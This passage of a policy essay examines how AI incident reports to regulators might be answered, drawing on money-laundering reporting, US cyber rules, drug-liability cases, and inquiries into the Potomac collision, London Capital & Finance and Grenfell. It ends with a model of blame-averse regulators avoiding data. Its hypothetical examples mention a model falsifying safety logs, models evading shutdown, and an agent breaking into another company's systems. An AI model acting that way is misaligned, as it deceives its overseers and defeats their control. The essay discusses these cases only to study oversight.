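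### What consent meant

Even an explicit yes from the NCA gives a firm only a defence to a money-laundering charge, according to the SRA's *SARs regime good practice FAQ*, which explains that some firms had wrongly taken "consent" as clearance or tacit permission. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, the NCA stopped using the word because of these misreadings. It now tells firms that they have a defence, and that the process does not replace their own duty to assess risks.

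The SRA document also advises that the NCA should refuse only when an investigation aimed at freezing the money is under way or likely to follow. A firm that gets its defence therefore learns that the police probably don't plan to freeze the money, but it doesn't learn whether the money is clean.

The protection is narrow in other ways. *Updated NCA SARs best practice guidance Nov 2025* (Cooper and Omozusi, 2025) notes that the NCA rejects open-ended requests and may close a request if the firm doesn't answer questions promptly. The NCA cannot grant a defence for something that has already happened, and the Gambling Commission warns casinos that a report made after the event is likely to carry less weight than one made before it.

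An AI incident report nearly always comes after the event, and the developer wants open-ended permission to keep an agent running for thousands of customers, rather than permission to make one payment on one date. The official's decision is also harder. A financial investigator decides whether to freeze some money, whereas an AI office would have to decide whether a model is safe enough to leave running, which could easily take months of testing. If seven working days of silence counted as permission, an understaffed office would approve nearly everything by default. Treating silence as refusal would protect the public better, but it could keep a harmless system offline until the office cleared its backlog.

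### Lessons from other firms' reports

American banks have complained for years that they hear nothing back after sending suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects them. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, too many to answer individually, and a reply could also reveal an investigation. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that authorities did not regularly tell banks how useful their reports had been.

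Congress responded in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires FinCEN to periodically give each bank a summary of which of its reports proved useful to law enforcement, as far as practicable and with exceptions for investigations and national security. FinCEN must also discuss trends with a cross-section of the industry. "As far as practicable" gives FinCEN a lot of discretion. Still, banks can learn from this kind of feedback what to look for, and nobody can mistake it for permission because it doesn't comment on a live case.

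The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) collects cases that show firms how investigators used their suspicious activity reports. The July 2025 edition contains examples that the agency received in October 2024. Nine months is fast enough for training bank staff, but an AI developer might have replaced its model twice by then.

The 2020 act also covers permission to continue. The police sometimes want a bank to leave a suspect's account open so that they can watch it. If an agency requests this in writing, the bank isn't liable under the money-laundering rules for keeping the account open within the terms of the request, and its supervisors can't penalise it for that alone. Here an official reply does move responsibility to the government, but only when the government wants the bank's help. The closest AI equivalent would be a police request to leave a hacker's agent running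 so that investigators could see what it attacked next.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI than for banking. FinCEN can describe a laundering method without identifying the bank that reported it, because it supervises thousands of them. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If the AI Office warned developers that "a provider" had caught its model falsifying safety logs, their engineers could probably guess which one quickly. NIS2 requires authorities to protect the reporting company's security and commercial interests when they share a report with other countries. It also lets them inform the public, after consulting the company, if this is necessary to prevent or deal with an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. The Commission has so far given some general feedback through the press, such as its remarks, covered by TNW, on OpenAI's wiki report.

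### The unfinished American cyber rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will soon give the United States a much larger reporting system. The system is meant to let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) help victims quickly, spot trends and warn others, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

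None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026). The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

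CIRCIA puts some duties on CISA too. If a report involves a continuing threat, CISA must immediately review it for technical clues that it can anonymise and pass on to others who may be at risk. This duty is stronger than any in the American AI laws, but it mostly benefits other potential victims. The act sets no deadline for CISA to give the reporting company its assessment of the incident.

The rule may also miss the AI incidents that caused the most concern in 2026, because a company has to report what happens to its own systems. When a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers, that company has suffered the incident, and the developer may have nothing to report under CIRCIA. CISA would then hear only from the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The updated voluntary form that CISA released on 9 November might help, because it asks for more detail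 about attackers' techniques so that staff can connect incidents that look unrelated.

### "We told the regulator"

Having reported a problem is a weaker defence than it sounds, though a developer will raise it when somebody sues or a regulator proposes a fine.

Drug companies have tested most thoroughly whether a regulator's silence protects a company that reported to it. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that way of injecting the drug. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had sent the FDA a revised warning in 1988, after the agency suggested changes. The FDA never responded to the revision, and in 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the existing wording. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let Levine keep her damages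 because the manufacturer was responsible for its label at all times and the rules would have allowed it to strengthen the warning without waiting for an answer.

Ten years later, in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained when a company has a defence. The company must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a stronger warning, and the FDA must have told the company that it would not approve one. The defence applies because the company can't obey both federal law and the state's duty to warn. An AI developer would rarely be in that position, since it can normally fix or withdraw its own model without asking anyone. It would come closer if an authority had ordered it to leave a faulty system unaltered as evidence.

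A report may even help the victim sue the developer. In the earlier example of the ammonia leaks, if the developer told Cal OES about the first leak but didn't warn the Stockton warehouse, the injured worker could use the report to prove that the developer had known about the fault for a month. But having reported the leak should at least make it harder for her to win punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness.

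Some laws limit how a report can be used against the company that submits it. Under CIRCIA, nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a required report, and claimants can't use the report as evidence. Federal and state regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report. A company that stays silent and then receives a subpoena loses much of this protection. Even when a company reports, victims can still sue over the incident and prove it in other ways. NIS2 provides that the "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability, but the company remains as liable as before for poor security. California's AI act contains no comparable protection. It exempts reports from public-records requests, but that alone would not stop a judge from ordering a developer to give its copy of a report to a claimant.

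Reporting is more useful against fines. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities setting a fine over a high-risk system must consider whether the company itself reported the breach and how well it cooperated. The article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't list these factors, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would presumably give some credit for honesty. An official's earlier approval may not protect a company from a fine. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had coordinated their prices after the country's competition court recognised their arrangement as a minor cartel and a law firm advised them that it was lawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither excused them from a fine under EU competition law. An incident report that the regulator never answered is therefore unlikely to prevent a fine either.

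A developer whose report goes unanswered therefore remains almost as responsible to its victims as before. The lack of an answer matters more when the developer and the state dispute who should pay, as the Mediator case suggests.

### Asking a developer to search its users' data

The regulator's feedback is often another question, and in the United States asking it can cause legal trouble. Suppose a developer reports that one customer used its agent to attack a water utility. The official will want to know whether others are doing the same, and may ask the developer to look through other customers' conversations.

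The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A developer that checks its users' conversations for its own reasons can usually give what it finds to the authorities without violating the amendment. If it searches because an official asked it to, a court may treat it as the government's agent. The search might then have needed a warrant, and prosecutors could be barred from using the evidence. Official encouragement can also turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railways' drug tests on their staff as government searches, even where federal rules permitted the tests but did not require them, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and wanted to share the results.

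Congress anticipated this problem in the law on child abuse images, which requires technology companies to report the images they find but expressly does not require them to search. Courts have mostly accepted that companies have their own reasons for searching. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo had not become a government agent, even though it had investigated a user and been in contact with the FBI, because it had a business interest in keeping such material off its service.

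The same court's ruling in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) could affect automatic monitoring. Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images and forwarded them without any employee viewing them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open the files, because they learned more than Google knew by doing so. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agency might need a warrant to read flagged conversations that nobody at the developer had read before sending them.

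The risk of losing evidence for lack of a warrant is smaller than it might seem for many AI alerts. Logs from a developer's own tests contain no customers' private data, so officials can ask for as many as they like. A genuine emergency can excuse the lack of a warrant. Losing evidence also matters much more to a prosecutor than to a regulator who only wants the agent switched off. But an official who doesn't yet know whether a case will lead to a prosecution has a reason to ask only about the model and leave questions about its users to somebody with a warrant.

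## Inquiries and public blame after an ignored alert

People who can't recover damages from a regulator may still get a public account of what it knew. The SEC inspector general's report on the Madoff fraud won investors no money, but it explained how the agency had missed the fraud. Similar accounts can come from legislative committees, which question ministers and agency heads; accident investigators, who look for the causes of crashes; coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths; and public inquiries, which governments set up after the worst disasters.

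Most of these bodies can demand documents and testimony, so a rule that keeps an incident report from the public may not keep it from them. They can't order anyone to pay, though. British law forbids a public inquiry to rule on civil or criminal liability. American law bars claimants from using the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, as evidence in a suit for damages. But these bodies can criticise an authority without first deciding that it owed the victims a duty or that acting on the warning would have saved them.

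### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet coming in to land at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that passed below the approach to one of the runways. Even if both aircraft were correctly positioned, they could come within about 75 feet of each other.

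The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but it also drew the helicopter routes and employed the controllers. An AI regulator will rarely be this closely involved in the systems it oversees, so it would usually deserve less of the blame.

Some of the earliest warnings came from the FAA's own staff. In 2013, after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area, controllers at the airport's tower proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of Route 4, and they made similar proposals in later years. In the investigators' analysis, reproduced in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), members of the controllers' group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted the idea. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that word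 only for hazards on the ground.

The FAA also had a great deal of data. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 390 a month, when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. Most were probably harmless, but 85 were near misses, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025).

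One FAA system was designed to flag risky events automatically. It produced 874 reports about the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near collision. They had mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An analyst who checks only whether an AI incident meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident could miss a danger in the same way.

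Other organisations knew less. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. The Army's reporting system contained no near-miss reports.

The NTSB named the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. It blamed the agency for placing the route so close to the runway's approach path, for not regularly reviewing its routes and data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

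The government's admission of liability covered much less. The family of Casey Crafton, one of the victims, had sued the government and the airlines. In its December 2025 answer, the United States (2025) admitted that it had breached a duty of care and so caused the accident, because the Army pilots had failed to see and avoid the jet. It also admitted that a controller had broken a rule on visual separation, in which pilots keep their own distance from aircraft they can see, but denied that this had caused the crash. Unlike the filing, the Associated Press describes the controller's mistake as part of the basis for liability.

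The government denied that a failure to analyse data had contributed to the crash. AVweb's *Government Acknowledges Role in DCA Collision* notes that it also denied the collision had been an "accident waiting to happen" and relied on the discretionary function exception against some of the claims. It therefore accepted liability for the pilots' mistakes in the last minutes of the flight, but not for anything the FAA had failed to do since 2013. The law probably influenced this choice, because deciding where to put a route arguably involves policy judgment and careless flying does not. The families can expect compensation, but a court may never rule on the ignored warnings.

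The FAA reassigned managers at the tower after the crash, even though controllers there had been asking it to move the route. Investigators thought this did not fit well with the FAA's stated commitment to a culture where staff can raise problems without fear. Some former employees told investigators they had feared retaliation for raising problems.

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the crash. On 14 March 2025 it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended closing it whenever planes were using the runway concerned. The controllers had tried unsuccessfully for more than a decade to get this change made.

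Changes that need Congress have been much slower. The Senate unanimously passed a bill on collision-avoidance equipment in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed its own bill 396 to 10 in April 2026 (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). By mid-November neither had become law, and both were due to expire at the end of the year (FOX 5 DC, *Flight 5342 families urge Congress to pass aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

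### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) borrowed money from the British public by selling "mini-bonds", some of which promised 8% annual interest. When it collapsed in January 2019, more than 11,000 people had invested around £237 million, according to the government's announcement *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*. In 2024 a High Court judge found that the business had been a Ponzi scheme.

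The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised LCF in June 2016, and the firm advertised this heavily. But a company didn't need authorisation to sell its own bonds, so the FCA's staff tended to treat the bonds as outside their remit, or "perimeter".

Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser in Yorkshire, sent the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a detailed warning about London Capital & Finance (LCF) in November 2015, before the FCA authorised the firm. Over the next three years, members of the public called the FCA's contact centre to say that the firm might be a fraud. Call handlers often failed to pass these allegations on, and some reassured callers because the firm was authorised. Another team repeatedly made LCF correct misleading advertisements, but treated each one as a separate problem. The FCA ordered the firm to withdraw its promotional material in December 2018, and LCF went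 into administration the following month.

The Treasury directed the FCA to commission an independent investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge. Gloster (2020) concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF effectively. Its staff had been too preoccupied with the regulatory perimeter, had never looked at LCF's business as a whole, and had too little training to spot signs of fraud in a firm's accounts.

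Gloster was cautious about causation. Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report* quotes a passage calling it "at the least, possible" that better regulation would have reduced the amount people invested. That would not have been enough to prove causation in court, and the FCA's statutory immunity ruled out a claim for carelessness.

The government compensated investors anyway. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which the industry funds, had already paid about £58 million to investors who had received regulated advice from LCF. In April 2021 the Treasury announced a separate scheme for most of the others and expected to pay around £120 million to about 8,800 people. They would get 80% of their investment, up to £68,000, minus any interest and other payments they had already received. Someone who had invested £10,000 and received £500 in interest would get £7,500.

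Ministers called the case exceptional and did not accept that the state must generally compensate people when a regulator fails. As with the FBI settlements, the payments set no precedent. But within about two years of the collapse, Gloster's report had made it much harder to argue that investors should bear the whole loss.

The consequences for individuals were milder. Andrew Bailey had run the FCA for most of the period and had since become governor of the Bank of England. Gloster told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that Bailey had asked her not to name him as responsible. Bailey replied that he accepted responsibility as chief executive and had objected only to any suggestion that he was personally culpable. He apologised to the investors and kept his job at the Bank. The FCA also apologised and, in its *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's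 Regulation*, accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it.

Bailey's distinction is reasonable, since the head of a large agency can't read every letter. It also shows how blame can end up with nobody, because the people who handled the warnings were too junior to take responsibility for the failure and the people at the top hadn't seen the warnings.

### Grenfell Tower

In July 2009 a fire spread up and across the outside of Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, and killed six people, three of them children. On 28 March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building regulations. She recommended that his department review its fire safety guidance, which she had found hard to understand, and make sure it dealt clearly with how fire spreads over the outside of a building. She also recommended encouraging landlords to fit sprinklers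 in high-rise blocks.

Pickles had to reply within 56 days and did so in 53. He wrote that the department was already planning a review and expected to publish new guidance in 2016–17. The department had not published it by 14 June 2017, when a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in west London ignited the building's new cladding and killed 72 people.

The department had another warning besides the coroner's letter. In 2001 it had paid for a large-scale test of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used at Grenfell. The panels burned so violently that the testers had to stop the test early. The department did not publish the results or tighten its guidance.

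The public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick, another retired appeal judge, published its final report in September 2024. It found dishonesty among the companies that sold the cladding and insulation, and failures by the council, the fire brigade and many others. It also found that the department had not treated the coroner's recommendation with any urgency, and that ministers' enthusiasm for cutting regulation had led officials to delay or disregard even matters affecting the safety of life. The department had left much of the guidance work to one relatively junior official, who told the inquiry that there were several occasions when he could potentially have prevented the fire.

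The government banned combustible materials on the outside of new high-rise homes in 2018, and Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022. In 2023 about 900 survivors, relatives and residents settled a civil claim for around £150 million with defendants including central government. The government accepted the inquiry's final recommendations in February 2025, some of them only in principle. Pickles had left the department two years before the fire, so he had no post there to resign from. Political accountability is generally weak for slow dangers because the people who receive a warning have often moved on by the time the harm occurs.

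### Rules that require an answer

Pickles had to answer the coroner by law, but he did not have to do what she recommended, and the same is true for recipients of coroners' reports today. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to any person or organisation with the power to reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. The coroner can't rule on whether the response is adequate or require a better one.

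In 2022 a coroner sent one of these reports to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government, after finding that online material about self-harm had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. A coroner could presumably send one to an AI regulator too.

*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France et al., 2023) examined coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022 that concerned medicines and found that about half of the expected replies were missing from the official website. Some recipients may have replied without anyone publishing the answer, so the true response rate is probably higher. There is no fine for failing to reply, but the chief coroner has begun to publish the names of organisations that don't, which exposes them to public embarrassment.

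The American rule for transport is stricter. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer a recommendation from the NTSB within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The statute doesn't impose this duty on the Army or on private companies.

The NTSB then publishes a grade for the response. It marked its recommendation on Route 4 "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action" because the FAA had done more than the NTSB asked. It marked its request for an alternative helicopter route "Open—Acceptable Response", meaning the FAA had promised suitable action but hadn't finished it.

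The board has long reported that recipients eventually accept about four-fifths of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, though it can take decades. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the board began recommending automatic systems to prevent train collisions. American railways finished installing them on the lines that the law required in 2020.

The FAA has also used its answers to refuse recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require tour operators in busy areas to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions and warns the pilots. In November 2024 the FAA answered that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. The Washington collision happened two months later. The NTSB's simulation found that such equipment would have given the jet's crew their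 first warning 59 seconds before impact, 40 seconds earlier than the one they got. The recommendation concerned tour operators, so accepting it would not have put the equipment on this jet. But there is now a record of when and why the FAA refused, and at the NTSB's hearing in 2025 an FAA official supported a much broader requirement.

Public inquiries have no comparable system. The British government normally responds to an inquiry's recommendations, but no statute sets a deadline or requires anyone to check whether the government kept its promises. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found in *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017) that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990.

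A duty to reply can't guarantee action, but it prevents an authority from rejecting a warning without telling anyone. The FAA's managers had no duty to reply to the controllers who wanted to move Route 4. If the managers had been required to explain in writing why the route should stay, they might have found it harder to keep.

### Can anyone find a warning after a disaster?

Officials can object that inquiries are unfair by design. Investigators already know what happened, so they can search years of files for the one document in which someone predicted it, and a large agency will nearly always have one.

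Psychologists have good evidence that knowing how events turned out distorts people's judgment. In the original experiment, published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the account. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

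Students who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. The students also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still couldn't ignore it. This tendency is now called hindsight bias.

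Hindsight bias also affects judgments about blame. Kamin and Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Others heard the same evidence and were also told that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed. Of these, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no noticeable difference.

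The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had already described the problem from the officials' side in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She asked why the United States had failed to expect Japan's attack in December 1941, even though its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In one message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. The request's meaning seemed obvious after the attack, but Japan was also collecting information about ships in Manila, Panama and American ports on the west coast, and other intelligence pointed to attacks on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the useful clues "signals" and everything else "noise", and argued that the noise had hidden the signals.

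### Whether the alert stood out

An inquiry can ask whether a competent official would have picked out the alert from everything else that had arrived by then. This is fairer than asking whether the file contained a warning, though the answer will sometimes count against the officials.

Suppose an AI authority receives 2,000 alerts a month, and 50 of them describe a model that evaded a shutdown. One of the 50 comes shortly before a death. Investigating that alert would have taken an analyst a week. But if nothing distinguished it from the other 49, the authority could have been sure of investigating it only by investigating all 50, which would take about 12 full-time analysts. Perhaps the authority should have had 12 more analysts. If so, the fault lies with whoever set its budget, or with managers who put staff on less important work, and the analyst who chose a different alert that week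 did nothing wrong. If only two such alerts had arrived that month, the authority could have investigated both, and the number of alerts would not excuse ignoring one.

The controller on duty during the Washington collision has a good defence under this test. About 20 seconds before impact, his display warned that the two aircraft were in conflict. Similar warnings had sounded during 18 of his radio transmissions in the previous half hour, and the NTSB cites research estimating that 81–87% of such warnings are a nuisance. He still responded within about six seconds.

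The FAA's managers have a much weaker excuse. No single encounter out of 15,214 stood out, but they didn't need to find the important one, because moving the route would have dealt with every future encounter on that stretch. The encounters clustered in particular places, including the crash site, and the controllers had pointed to the same place. The volume of data strengthened the warning here, and the managers had years to consider it.

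The LCF case is less clear. The FCA oversaw tens of thousands of firms, so one caller's accusation of fraud may well not have stood out. Repeated accusations against one small firm that also kept publishing misleading advertisements should have stood out, but only to someone who could see all the evidence together. The FCA's main failure was that nobody was responsible for doing this. Gloster's report would be even more persuasive if it had compared LCF with firms that drew a similar number of complaints and turned out to be honest.

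Grenfell is the easiest case. It's hard to think of a warning that would stand out more. Coroners sent only a few hundred such letters a year, mostly to hospitals and other health bodies. Kirkham, a judge, wrote this one after hearing weeks of evidence about six deaths. She named the guidance that needed reviewing, and the law required the minister to reply. She didn't predict a fire in this particular cladding, but her recommendation concerned the right danger.

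### What a logged AI alert changes

An AI authority with a good electronic log can't plausibly deny that it received an alert. The log may show the minute the alert arrived, who opened it and how long they spent reading it. These details help an inquiry, but they could also worsen hindsight bias. In the earlier example of the hospital chains, five weeks passed between the developer's report and the deaths. A committee that reads only that report will see five weeks of inaction, even if the analyst dealt with 900 other alerts in the meantime.

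The authority's best protection is to keep the other 900 alerts as well, along with the priority staff gave each one and a record of how many people were working. If it deletes the alerts it dismissed, it can no longer show how hard the important one was to spot among them.

A complete log would let an inquiry test directly whether the authority should have acted on an alert. The inquiry could mix the alert that preceded the harm with 100 others from the same fortnight and ask experienced analysts who don't know what happened next to rank them. Finding such analysts may be difficult after a famous disaster, because they must not have followed the news. If most of them ranked the alert near the top, the authority should have acted on it. If they ranked it 60th, the inquiry should probably look at staffing or at the quality of the developer's report instead. The FAA or the FCA could not easily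 have run such a test, because the warnings they received were scattered among letters, telephone calls, radar data and meetings.

Written reasons would help too. The analyst could have noted that the report was credible, that no other hospital was known to use the model in the same way, and that someone should check again in two weeks. That note would record what the analyst knew before anyone had died, which is much better evidence than the analyst's later memory. An inquiry could also find out whether anyone had checked again as planned. Pickles's promise that the department would produce new guidance by 2016–17 looked reasonable at the time, and it became damning only because the department didn't keep it.

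None of this helps an authority that never opened the alert, since it has no assessment to defend. If software ranked the alert low and staff were working through the list in order, the authority has a better defence, but investigators will then ask who tested the software and whether it had missed serious alerts before.

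## Whether responsibility makes regulators want less raw data

A complete log protects an authority that handled its alerts sensibly, but an authority that expects to miss many of them might prefer to keep no log, or to receive no alerts.

If people blame an agency more for harm it was warned about than for harm that surprised everyone, the agency may accept less raw data than it would if it cared only about preventing harm. It might turn down a data feed, for example, or raise the threshold for what companies must report. But agencies also do these things for other reasons, so a cut in reporting is not enough to show that officials feared blame.

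### A simple model of blame

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the share of the real dangers in a feed that the agency catches in time to prevent harm. Let K be the blame it gets when harm follows an alert in its log, and U the blame when harm comes unannounced. Without the feed, each real danger costs the agency U. With the feed, the agency avoids blame for the dangers it catches and gets K for each one it misses, which averages (1 − q)K. An agency that wants only to minimise blame therefore refuses the feed when

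(1 − q)K > U

If K is five times U, the agency wants the feed only if it expects to catch more than 80% of the real dangers.

Suppose the feed contains 2,000 alerts a month, and 40 of them concern real dangers. The staff have time to read 500, pick them at random, and recognise 90% of the real dangers they read about. They will read about ten of the 40 and recognise nine, so q is 0.225. Count each harm the agency wasn't alerted to as one unit of blame, and each harm it was alerted to but missed as five. Refusing the feed brings the agency 40 units of blame a month, while accepting it brings 155, because the agency misses 31 dangers. The agency would much rather refuse the feed, even though the public would lose nine chances a month to prevent harm.

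Better sorting helps more than hiring more readers. If staff still picked alerts at random, they would have to read nearly 1,800 of the 2,000 before the agency wanted the feed. If software puts 36 of the 40 real dangers among the 500 alerts that staff read, q rises to 0.81 and the loss from accepting the feed is 38 units. The agency then slightly prefers to receive the feed, but would prefer not to if staff recognised 88% of the dangers instead of 90%.

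The other way to change the agency's preference is to blame it for what it ought to have known, as the European Court of Human Rights does under the *Osman* test. This raises U, the blame for each unannounced harm. If U rises from one unit to four, refusing the feed brings 160 units of blame, and even the agency that reads at random will accept it. If K and U are equal, the agency has no reason to stay ignorant, because any feed that helps it catch anything is worth having.

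This works only if outsiders find out what the agency chose not to know. They can easily discover a letter turning down a cloud provider's feed, but they are less likely to notice that the agency set a reporting threshold too high four years earlier.

Secrecy also affects the calculation, because an agency gets the heavier blame only if somebody discovers that the alert was on file. In the example, the agency that reads at random would accept the feed if the chance of discovery were below about 7%. A blame-averse agency may therefore prefer to collect data and hide it, since it can still use hidden data to prevent harm.

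The model leaves out any credit for the harm that officials prevent. The agency that reads at random would want the feed only if preventing one harm were worth almost 13 times the blame for an unannounced one. Politicians will rarely give that much credit for a disaster that didn't happen. But many people who work at safety agencies care deeply about saving lives, and preventing a harm may well be worth that much to them.

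### Other reasons to avoid information

Economists have studied officials' fear of criticism in other settings. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants both to do a good job and to look competent. The regulator must be either tough or generous with a company without being sure of its costs, which the company knows. The company complains publicly, or "squawks", when a tough decision is a mistake, and keeps quiet about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators still try to decide correctly, but less able ones are generous too often because nobody will expose a generous mistake.

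Leaver tested this on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the commission should review its prices, which the utility won't like. Leaver expected commissioners with longer terms to worry less about their reputations and so to order more reviews. If utilities were instead buying commissioners' favour, longer terms should have meant fewer reviews. The data fitted the first prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, and with savings of around $20 a year for the average household.

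Leaver's results support the blame model's assumption that officials avoid mistakes others can expose. A log can show that an agency ignored a warning, but there is usually no comparable record to expose an agency that never asked for one. Her results are not evidence that agencies refuse data, however, because her regulators don't choose how much information to receive.

An agency may also want fewer alerts because the ones it gets have become useless. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studies banks that must report suspicious transactions. A bank can be fined for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. If the fines are high enough, the bank's safest course is to report almost everything, and the government can then no longer tell from the reports which transactions the bank found suspicious.

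The same could happen with AI. Suppose a developer records 1,000 unusual events, of which ten are dangerous, and its engineers correctly judge 90% of the dangerous events and 90% of the harmless ones. If the developer reports only the events they think are dangerous, it sends 108 reports, nine of them about real dangers. If it fears a fine and reports all 1,000, a regulator with time to read only 108 will find about one of the ten dangerous events.

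Takáts found American evidence consistent with this. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. But prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage them from filing the weakest ones.

Pressure on banks does not always have this effect. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential Italian data and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took some action afterwards. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

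Fear of blame and fear of having too much to process can both lead an agency to ask for less data, but they should lead to different attitudes towards an archive. An agency worried only about its workload could store the extra data unread and search it when something came up, whereas one worried about blame would object to keeping the data at all, because an inquiry would look there.

Sociologists have studied more directly whether officials find ignorance useful. In *The value of ignorance*, McGoey (2007) examined how British regulators handled the suspicion that antidepressants such as Prozac made some users suicidal. From interviews with the medicines regulator's expert advisers, she argued that the regulators used ignorance strategically, to absolve themselves of liability for not disclosing the adverse effects when they first learned of them. The main case in *The logic of strategic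 ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. McGoey suggests that in drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to have known the least.

In McGoey's antidepressant case, officials already had the information and played down what they knew. A good electronic log makes that harder. Officials who wanted to be able to plead ignorance about an AI model might therefore have to limit what the agency collects in the first place.

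A regulator could stop wanting raw data without anyone planning it. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, 2022) describes people at work who tend to ignore signs of trouble, and it does not treat an organisation as having a single strategy set by its leaders. An AI office could lose interest in raw logs because each of its analysts found the summaries more convenient. An investigator who later searched the office's emails would find no decision to avoid the logs.

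### Pollution monitors that stop on bad days

Some of the best evidence that public authorities avoid inconvenient data comes from air pollution monitoring. The EPA sets the national limits, but state and local governments run the monitors that check whether each county meets them. If a county fails, the state has to impose expensive controls on factories there. But a monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its required readings in any three months, and the EPA ignores the missing days. In the blame model, K is high and U is close to zero.

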